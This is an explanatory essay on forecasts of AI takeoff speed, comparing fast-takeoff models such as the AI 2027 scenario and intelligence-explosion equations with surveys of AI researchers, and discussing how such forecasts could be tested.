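# Expert forecasts of AI takeoff speed: whether they are too slow, and why

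## What takeoff speed means and how to test forecasts of it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly this happens. In some models and scenarios, this takes months or a few years, but most surveyed experts expect it to take much longer. The difference matters because a shorter takeoff would give governments, companies and the public less time to react. People often argue about whether the experts' forecasts are too slow, and whether some bias in their judgement is to blame, before agreeing on what those forecasts predict.

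### Takeoff and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people across most cognitive work. Takeoff speed concerns what happens after that date. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished sharply between the two, noting that a person can expect a very long wait before takeoff begins and still expect it to go very quickly once it does.

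Two hypothetical forecasters, Ada and Ben, roughly agree on when AI will vastly surpass every human, but on almost nothing before then. Ada expects AGI in 2055 and vastly superhuman AI six months later. Ben expects AGI in 2028 and vastly superhuman AI in 2055. Ben therefore expects 27 years in which human-level machines are an ordinary part of life, while Ada expects six months. If AGI arrived in 2028, Ada's timeline would be badly wrong, but she could still forecast a six-month takeoff.

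Ben's combination of views may be common. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe from AI now pair very short AGI timelines with a very slow takeoff. She also notes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to use the term for less capable systems, which makes the takeoff that follows look longer. So Ben and Ada may disagree partly about what counts as AGI.

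Surveys also define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differently. In its surveys of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts uses the term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) uses it for a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar. Years could pass between the two milestones. If takeoff starts at HLMI, those years are part of it under Müller and Bostrom's definition but come before it under AI Impacts' definition.

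### Good, Bostrom and Christiano

People usually trace the idea of a fast takeoff to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), though Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds earlier versions in work by Alan Turing from 1951 and by Good himself from 1959. Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The term now covers any large acceleration of AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use it to mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months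 or less.

Good's argument gives the direction of change but not its speed. Each round of redesign might take a week or ten years, and improvements might get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that the first machine would be built within the twentieth century. It was not, so his claim about what would happen next remains untested.

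Bostrom tried to say what the rate depends on. He wrote the speed at which a system's intelligence improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Bostrom's fraction divides optimization power, the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, by recalcitrance, which is how hard the system is to improve. Optimization power grows if AI takes over its own design, and recalcitrance grows if the easy gains run out. He defines takeoff as beginning when a machine matches an adult who has ordinary access to information and tools, and ending when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Both human standards are fixed at their 2014 level.

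Bostrom defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as lasting months or years, and a fast one as lasting minutes, hours or days. In his account, decades would give people time to train experts, negotiate treaties and build new institutions. Months or years would let them adapt existing institutions. In a matter of hours, only earlier preparations would help. Bostrom granted that no change of this size has ever happened at moderate or fast speed, which makes the base rate zero, but he still argued that a slow takeoff was improbable.

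In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a definition based on economic output rather than intelligence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* presents it alongside Bostrom's. By Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Even this "slow" takeoff would involve very fast growth. Output takes about 23 years to double at 3% growth a year, and doubling it in four years requires about 19% a year. Bostrom would call a transition of a few years moderate. Someone who predicts a slow takeoff without giving a definition could therefore mean a century of gradual change or the fastest economic boom on record.

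AI Impacts also searched the historical record for growth more abrupt than Christiano's slow pattern, meaning that output doubled over a period of any length without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found two apparent cases. World output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, and again between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. The estimates for such remote periods are based on little evidence. The two cases are precedents for growth speeding up suddenly, but not for a transition within a few years, because even the faster doubling took a millennium.

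### Three yardsticks

The simplest measure of takeoff speed is the time between two capability milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives the project's estimate as 1.5 years if developers go at full speed. Bostrom and the surveys use different endpoints, so this estimate can't be compared directly with theirs. A single duration also doesn't show whether capability rises steadily. In a model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), takeoff lasts 18 months, with the first half of the rise in capability taking about 15 months and the second half about three.

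Takeoff speed can also be expressed as a multiplier on the pace of AI progress. Chan and colleagues point out that if the pace rises tenfold, progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks. Using a multiplier requires a measure of progress. One is effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, measured as the compute an older method would need to match a newer model. A new algorithm that gets the same result from half the chips doubles the effective compute of existing chips. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%, based on how long the task takes a skilled human.

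A multiplier for research speed can differ from the overall speed-up because it may assume a fixed amount of compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models research as going ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start, for the same amount of compute. But compute also changes, and quadrupling it only doubles the pace at a given level of capability, so the overall speed-up could be more or less than ten. Whether a multiplier keeps rising depends largely on how quickly new improvements get harder to find, which modellers summarise in a number called r.

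The third yardstick is economic output, as in Christiano's definition. National statistics offices already measure it, and it captures changes that people outside AI companies would notice. But output can lag far behind capability, or stay flat and then jump.

AI takeoff can therefore be fast when measured by capabilities and slow when measured by economic growth. In the classic fast-takeoff view that Cotra describes, AI that has automated AI research improves itself through software alone and becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. AI would pass capability milestones in rapid succession during a year of unremarkable growth. On that view the delay before growth rises is short, because the new AI needs only months or less to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. But the delay could also be much longer. Sarma, Bhatt and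 colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, note that productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after American factories adopted electricity. They add that software spreads much faster than electric motors did.

Conversely, gradual AI progress can lead to a fast takeoff, as *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains. Suppose AI has improved gradually for many years and still accounts for only 0.1% of world output, but its output now grows tenfold each year while the rest grows by 3%. Total output rises by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third, then multiplies more than fivefold in the fourth. Although the AI sector's growth rate stays constant, the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test because output doubles within a year with no earlier four-year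 doubling.

### How forecasters state and score a probability

A forecaster who says "AGI in 2040" is usually summarizing a wide range of possible dates with one number. Müller and Bostrom instead asked each respondent for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The 50% year is the respondent's median, meaning they think HLMI is as likely to arrive before it as after. The 10% year is their tenth percentile, an early date by which they think HLMI is unlikely but far from impossible.

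A group of forecasters also has a median, the middle answer when all their answers are put in order, which causes some confusion. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the group median for the 50% year was 2040, while the mean was 2081. Answers could range from 2012 to 5000, and a few very late dates raise a mean but barely change a median.

A conditional forecast assumes that some other event has happened. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to suppose that HLMI exists, then to give the chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and within thirty. This is the right form for a question about takeoff because it separates how long takeoff lasts from when it starts. Subtracting one group median date from another can give a misleading takeoff length. For example, if three people expect AGI in 2030, 2040 and 2060, with takeoffs of one year, thirty years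 and one year respectively, the median date for AGI is 2040 and the median date for the end of takeoff is 2061. The gap is 21 years, although two of the three expect takeoff to last one year.

Forecasters can score a forecast once its question resolves, meaning that events have settled it under criteria written beforehand. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so a 10% forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. One bad score proves little, because over many questions, about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen.

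Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. It is uncertain whether their skill carries over to a long-range question without precedent, and Sarma and colleagues see a general shortage of resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration on AGI. A conditional forecast can be scored only once its condition has come true and the outcome is known. No forecast of how long it takes to get from human-level AI to something far beyond it has been scored yet, so every test of such forecasts has to be indirect.

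### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that experts expect a slower takeoff than the scenarios describe is about opinion, so surveys and panels can establish it if the experts and the scenario writers are forecasting the timing of the same event. Often they are forecasting different events. Sarma and colleagues observe that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

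A gap between expert forecasts and a takeoff scenario does not show that the experts are wrong, even when both use the same definitions. The scenario is also a forecast with doubtful assumptions, and no takeoff has confirmed it. If a model's estimate is eighteen months and the median expert's is twenty years, the difference does not show which is wrong. The expert may also have given the model's estimate a 10% chance.

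Old forecasts with known outcomes can test the claim that experts' past AI forecasts were too slow, but checking too early can bias the result. Suppose someone gives ten milestones a median date of 2030 each, and three of them happen by the end of 2026. A reviewer who looks only at those three will find the forecaster too slow every time, even though anyone who gives a median expects some events to happen before it. A fair count includes the seven milestones that haven't happened yet. Even a fair count would mostly test timelines, because past forecasters mostly predicted when AI would manage particular feats. If their predicted dates were usually too late, that is a good reason to expect AGI sooner, but a weaker reason to expect a shorter takeoff afterwards. Ada, whose timeline to AGI may be decades long, already expects a short takeoff.

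The claim that bias explains the gap is the hardest to establish. Psychologists can show that people underestimate compound growth, for example, but the bias would also have to affect AI experts on this kind of question, and be large enough to make them forecast decades instead of months. The rival explanation is that experts have substantive reasons for their forecasts, such as a belief that experiments will always need scarce chips and time. If faulty arithmetic is the cause, correcting it should move their forecasts toward the scenarios. If they have substantive reasons, their forecasts should follow their beliefs about bottlenecks, and they should cite those beliefs in their written rationales.

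Some early evidence suggests that disagreements about takeoff speed are substantive, rather than a failure to extrapolate steep trends. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The interviewees largely agreed that AI would get better at coding and mathematics and then become an autonomous developer of AI. Their predictions split after that, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. If the split came from an inability to extrapolate a steep trend, it should have appeared earlier. But the sample is small, and only about one in seven of the people invited took part. Company researchers also see more of the evidence than academics do, and have a larger stake in the answer.

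## What the fast-takeoff models predict

People who argue that experts expect too slow a takeoff usually compare the experts' forecasts with a few models and one scenario, all published since early 2025. The models describe what happens once AI can do most or all of the work of improving AI. Many of them hold the supply of chips fixed and estimate how much AI could improve through better algorithms, data and code alone. Explosive progress from these improvements alone is called a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

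### The feedback loop

The first step is a sudden increase in the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the new workforce from tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands of researchers.

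This assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher costs about as much to run as today's systems, which may not be true at first. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI that needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies of it would do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until someone made it cheaper to run.

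In the second step, the AI workforce improves the software, so the same chips can run more or better AI researchers, which improve the software again. But improvements also get harder to find, and whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next one takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

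Now suppose each doubling of efficiency takes only 50% more papers than the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. The third takes four and a half papers, which four researchers write in about five weeks. Research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the number of papers needed. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and if the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The dividing line between the two cases is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last. Every doubling then takes two months, and growth is exponential.

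Economists express the same idea as an equation. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of effective research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which the software improves:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, they get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting a multiple of A for E, and dividing both sides by A, gives the percentage growth rate, where c is a constant:

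growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

Modellers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. As the software improves, growth accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1. In the toy example, r is about 0.6 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

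### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI automates research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human research effort behind it has grown. If software efficiency doubled 1.4 times while research effort doubled once, r was 1.4. Forethought reports this value as the central estimate for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, from an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch's central estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems.

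Chan and colleagues rely on newer work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, and two extend below 1, one as low as 0.38. The data therefore favour acceleration but don't rule out a fizzle.

The estimates may also be biased in either direction. They come from years when the supply of chips was growing quickly, and some ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), pay off mainly at large scale. The estimates may therefore attribute to software some gains that also needed more chips. If so, r would be lower with chips held fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including these would raise r. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, so their estimate depends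 on where they draw the field's boundary.

The estimates also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They track how efficiently developers can train a model of a given ability, but the number of AI researchers a company can use depends on how efficiently a trained model runs. More efficient training gives a company better AI researchers rather than more of them. To connect the two, Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could underestimate that number as well as overestimate it, since one brilliant researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

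### A tenfold faster pace in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates from the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. How quickly growth accelerates depends on λ − β, which is 0.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long.

The calculation starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long better software now takes to double training efficiency. The next three doublings take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the ninth takes about two weeks. All nine take about 17 months, after which the software is 512 times as good as at the start and is improving more than ten times as fast as today.

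This result needs several assumptions besides the value of r:

- AI does all the research from the first day, with no tasks left for people.
- r stays the same over a 512-fold improvement, although it must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.
- Shortages of chips for experiments, or of data, do not hold progress back, which is where many of the sceptical researchers disagree.
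- Improved software goes to work immediately, with no wait while a new model trains.

The equation itself may also fail at such speeds. Economists have tested it on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in the calculation.

The average value of λ, 1.40, is odd too. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that λ is at most 1 in the economic theory behind the equation, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by about 2.6. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23. With the same λ of 1, an r of 1.9 gives about 14 months and an r of 1.2 gives about three years, so values of r that all count as explosive can imply quite different amounts of warning.

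The length of the first doubling matters just as much. Chan and colleagues start from the current pace, even though they expect the automated workforce to be far larger than today's. Eth and Davidson guess that the extra labour would cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month instead of 4.5, the tenfold pace would arrive in under four months.

Eth and Davidson also use a first doubling of one month to illustrate different values of r. If r is 3, the following doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows in the second case, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They estimate that this roughly matches the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems, including gains from more and better chips. So even if r is below 1, progress could still be fast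 in the first year after full automation, and it would start from AI that was already as good as top researchers.

### AI 2027's takeoff forecast

The best-known fast-takeoff scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a leading American company automates its own research and goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the reasoning behind those dates.

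The AI 2027 takeoff forecast divides takeoff into three gaps between four milestones. The first milestone is a superhuman coder, which does the programming in AI research as well as the best human programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard for all of AI research. The third is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is far better at AI research than any human. The last is artificial superintelligence, which is far better than the best human at every cognitive task.

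For each gap, they estimated how long human researchers would take to cross it without help from AI or more computing power for training. They then estimated how much AI would speed up software research at each milestone and ran simulations in which the speed-up rose gradually from one milestone to the next.

| Milestone | Median forecast | Date in the scenario | Human-only time to next milestone | Speed-up of software research |
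|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | August 2027 | 19 years | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 95 years | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | December 2027 | – | 2,000 times |

The second gap, from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one, illustrates the method. Human researchers would need 19 years to close it, but the median forecast is four months, which implies an average speed-up of nearly 60 times.

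Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast includes bottlenecks. They thought a superhuman coder would make programming about 100 times as fast but research as a whole only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and choose what to try next. Later speed-ups in the forecast are much larger because AI also takes over those choices.

The median of about 13 months is very uncertain. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. For the last gap, the 80% interval for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years. According to a disclaimer added later, the forecast relies substantially on intuition because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from.

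*AI 2027* also assumed an early starting date. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out. Treating the scenario as a central prediction therefore means comparing the experts with something faster than at least one of the authors expected.

### The authors' revisions

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its models of timelines and takeoff with a single one, the *AI Futures Model*, which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old timelines model had. Changes to the model, some of which corrected mistakes, accounted for more of this shift than new evidence did. The old version had implicitly assumed that steady growth in software efficiency never gets harder to sustain. It had also left out the computing power that experiments need, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before coding was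 fully automated.

The predicted takeoff became slower for a different reason. The new model gives a central role to research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if research taste were the only thing improving. Growth in computing power, which the old takeoff forecast excluded, makes up part of the difference. With Lifland's settings, the AI Futures Project still found a 38% chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median.

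In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their timelines again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder, the project's newer milestone for full coding automation, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their main reason was that AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than they expected.

Looking at the same year's evidence, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead came to expect automated coding sooner, but their takeoff model gave a slower takeoff after it. In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the time needed to train a new AI model before new algorithms can be put to use, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also worried that the takeoff model might leave out other steps that have to happen in sequence, so he set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter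 of his simulations.

### How AI 2027's predictions have done

*AI 2027* contains enough dated predictions to compare with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, estimated that real progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario's. One clear miss was the prediction of an 85% score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes faults in real software. Actual progress was much slower. The overall estimate is 58–66% when averaged over categories of prediction, but counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

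By August 2026, the estimate had risen to 70–90%. Some of the rise may come from the authors dropping the old predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was close to what happened. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects, which had not happened, and the leading American company has stronger security than its real counterparts had. The scenario was furthest off on how much attention the public would pay to AI, at least as measured by the survey question its authors had chosen. They also concluded that AI had been speeding up research less at the start of the scenario than they had thought in 2025.

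This is a fairly good record for such a specific story, although the people who wrote it also graded it. But none of the predictions graded so far covers takeoff itself, the months when research becomes 25 or 250 times as fast, because the superhuman coder does not arrive in the scenario until March 2027.

### The time each round takes

When r is above 1, the equation for software quality has a vertical asymptote, meaning that quality becomes infinite on a particular date. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, this would happen about 19 months after full automation, less than two months after the pace passed ten times today's. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since some limit would prevent it. He objects that even an idealised model should not reach an asymptote so easily.

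The equation treats improvement as continuous, so every gain immediately helps produce the next. In practice, somebody has to design a better system, build it and put it to work before it can contribute. Ord calls this delay the generation time. It may be seconds for rewriting the software tools around a model, months for improving the way a model trains, and decades for replacing the machines that make chips. The fastest improvement cycles affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the rest of the system improves too.

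If the generation time has a minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds fit into a given period. Each round adds a finite amount, so quality stays finite however large the gains are. An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

An example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows how this could happen. Suppose AI researchers run on computer chips and need two years to double the chips' speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If the doublings instead took one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, each would still be shorter than the last, but their total length would have no limit, so there would be no asymptote.

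More generally, Ord proves that two conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient: the generation times must add up to a finite total, and quality must grow without bound over successive generations. Large gains per generation cannot compensate for generations that stay too long. The gains can get smaller, as long as they do not shrink too fast.

This changes the fast-takeoff models less than it might seem to, because growth can be faster than exponential without any asymptote. If improved software reaches the AI researchers only once every three months, roughly the length of a long training run today, then with Chan and colleagues' numbers software quality never becomes infinite. Its growth still reaches ten times today's pace, but after about 27 months instead of 17.

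In Ord's own picture of an intelligence explosion, automation first shortens the generation time from human speeds towards machine speeds, and growth accelerates. Once the generation time reaches a minimum, growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate until the software approaches some ceiling. He also points out that a takeoff can be dangerous without any acceleration. If automation made research ten times as fast and nothing else changed, each year would bring a decade of progress.

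Ord's argument weakens the case for relying on r. Researchers measure r from how software responded to extra effort over a limited range, but whether growth explodes depends on what happens far outside that range and on how short the generation time can become. An r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is some evidence against it. But near the boundary, small differences in the true values lead to completely different outcomes, and the measurements are too rough to detect them. Ord suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

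### How long a takeoff the models allow

The modellers' central estimates of takeoff mostly lie between one and two years. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project reported median times from full coding automation to superintelligence of about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland. The project's estimate of 1.5 years at full speed ends at an easier milestone, AI that beats top human experts. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 17 months ends when research is going ten times as fast, instead of when AI reaches a given level of ability. All of these are forecasts of what is technically possible or what a formula implies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now make their forecasts conditional on nobody slowing development, whereas an expert answering a survey may well have regulation in mind.

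Fast-takeoff forecasts have tails that extend far beyond their medians. In December 2025, Lifland, who co-wrote the best-known fast-takeoff scenario, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full coding automation within a year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three years. That leaves a 40% chance of a slower takeoff. An expert who expects takeoff to last five years disagrees with Lifland's median but is well within the range he considers plausible.

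Much of the spread comes from inputs that nobody has measured well. One is how much AI currently speeds up programmers. In August 2026, Kokotajlo considered estimates from 1.04 to 4 times and settled on 2. Other poorly measured inputs are the value of r with chips held fixed, the minimum generation time, and the rate at which AI gets better at choosing experiments. Better data would narrow the range only if modellers also agreed on how the inputs fit together. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values, and he expected little evidence on takeoff speed to appear in 2026.

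## Surveys of AI researchers

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of AI experts about takeoff speed in 2012 and 2013, more than a decade before anyone published these models. AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers similar questions since 2016. In every survey, the median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI will far surpass people within two years of matching them.

### The 2012–13 poll

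Müller and Bostrom asked for the chance of machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within two years of HLMI and within thirty years. They set a lower bar for HLMI than AI Impacts does. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. The median answers were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty, but the four groups' answers differed widely.

| Group | Replies | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
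|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |

In Müller and Bostrom's survey, people at the conferences on general AI were the most confident about takeoff and the most willing to reply. They supplied 42% of the answers, which raised the overall figures. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI who had spoken at the philosophy conference, refused to take part in "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom wrote again to 28 people who had not replied, but only three answered, too few to show whether non-respondents held different views.

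The most-cited authors are probably the best guide to what technical researchers thought at the time. Their medians of 5% and 50% come from only 29 people but are close to those in much larger later surveys.

### The AI Impacts questions

AI Impacts recruits survey participants through their publications rather than through conferences about advanced AI. For the 2016 survey, it contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Katja Grace and four co-authors, 2017). The 2022 survey drew 738 responses, a 17% response rate. For 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could find who had published at any of six leading venues the year before, and offered them $50. It received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024)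 reports the 2023 results, and a 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also covers 2022.

Far fewer than 2,778 people answered the questions about takeoff. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts asked each person only one of three questions about an intelligence explosion, so about 300 people answered each. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of the questions.

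One question closely follows Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents assumed that HLMI will exist, then estimated the chance that within two years, and within thirty, there would be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". A note in brackets defined this as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Read literally, the note makes the test easier to pass, because HLMI that became a hundred times cheaper to run would arguably count as vastly better without being any more intelligent.

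Respondents also estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten", over the same two periods.

The last question asked respondents how likely the feedback-loop argument was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. Under this argument, the loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

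### What researchers answered in 2023

In 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans was 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 60% within thirty years. The median estimates for a dramatic speed-up of technology over the same periods were 20% and 80%. Different people answered the two questions, but the higher figures for technology make sense because millions of AI workers no better than good human engineers could greatly speed up invention.

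In the second pair of figures, the median respondent thought something like a tenfold speed-up, which would be an enormous change, was 80% likely within thirty years of HLMI. These researchers' doubts are mostly about whether it would happen almost at once.

On the feedback-loop argument, AI Impacts published the full spread of the 299 answers:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
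|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be right, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median answer was "about even chance", but it would have been "unlikely" if another 3% of respondents had chosen a lower answer. Grace and colleagues point out that a majority rated the argument at about even or better, but 71% also rated it at about even or worse. The argument is also fairly easy to accept as worded, since the loop only "could" have this effect, and only if AI already does nearly all research.

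Researchers also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In 2016, at least a quarter of those asked about vastly better AI within two years of HLMI gave it a chance of 1% or less, and at least a quarter gave it 25% or more. Among those asked about explosive technological improvement over the same period, at least a quarter gave it 5% or less, and at least a quarter gave it 50% or more.

### From two years to thirty

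The two-year and thirty-year answers together say something about how people expect takeoff to unfold. Imagine a respondent who gives exactly the median answers for vastly better AI, 10% and 60%. The simplest belief that could lie behind the 10% is a constant chance every year, like the chance of an earthquake. Thirty years contain fifteen two-year periods, and in each of them there would be a 90% chance that the change does not happen. The chance that it happens at some point in thirty years would be:

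1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 0.79

If the yearly chance of vastly better AI were constant, a 10% chance within two years would imply a 79% chance within thirty, well above the 60% that the respondent stated. For the speed-up of technology, the same assumption turns a 20% chance within two years into 96% within thirty, compared with a stated 80%. In both cases, the yearly chance must therefore fall over time. For vastly better AI, it averages about 5% in the first two years and about 3% in the next 28.

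The imagined respondent's yearly chance of takeoff falls over time, which fits better with uncertainty about whether takeoff is possible than with a long, steady climb. If getting from HLMI to vastly better AI took decades of gradual work, the chance of finishing in the first two years would be close to zero, and the yearly chance would rise as the work neared completion. Suppose instead that the respondent sees a one-in-three chance that some lasting barrier keeps AI from ever becoming vastly better than people, and otherwise expects a constant chance of about 8% a year. They would answer 10% for two years and 61% for thirty. The yearly chance falls because every year without a takeoff makes the barrier more likely.

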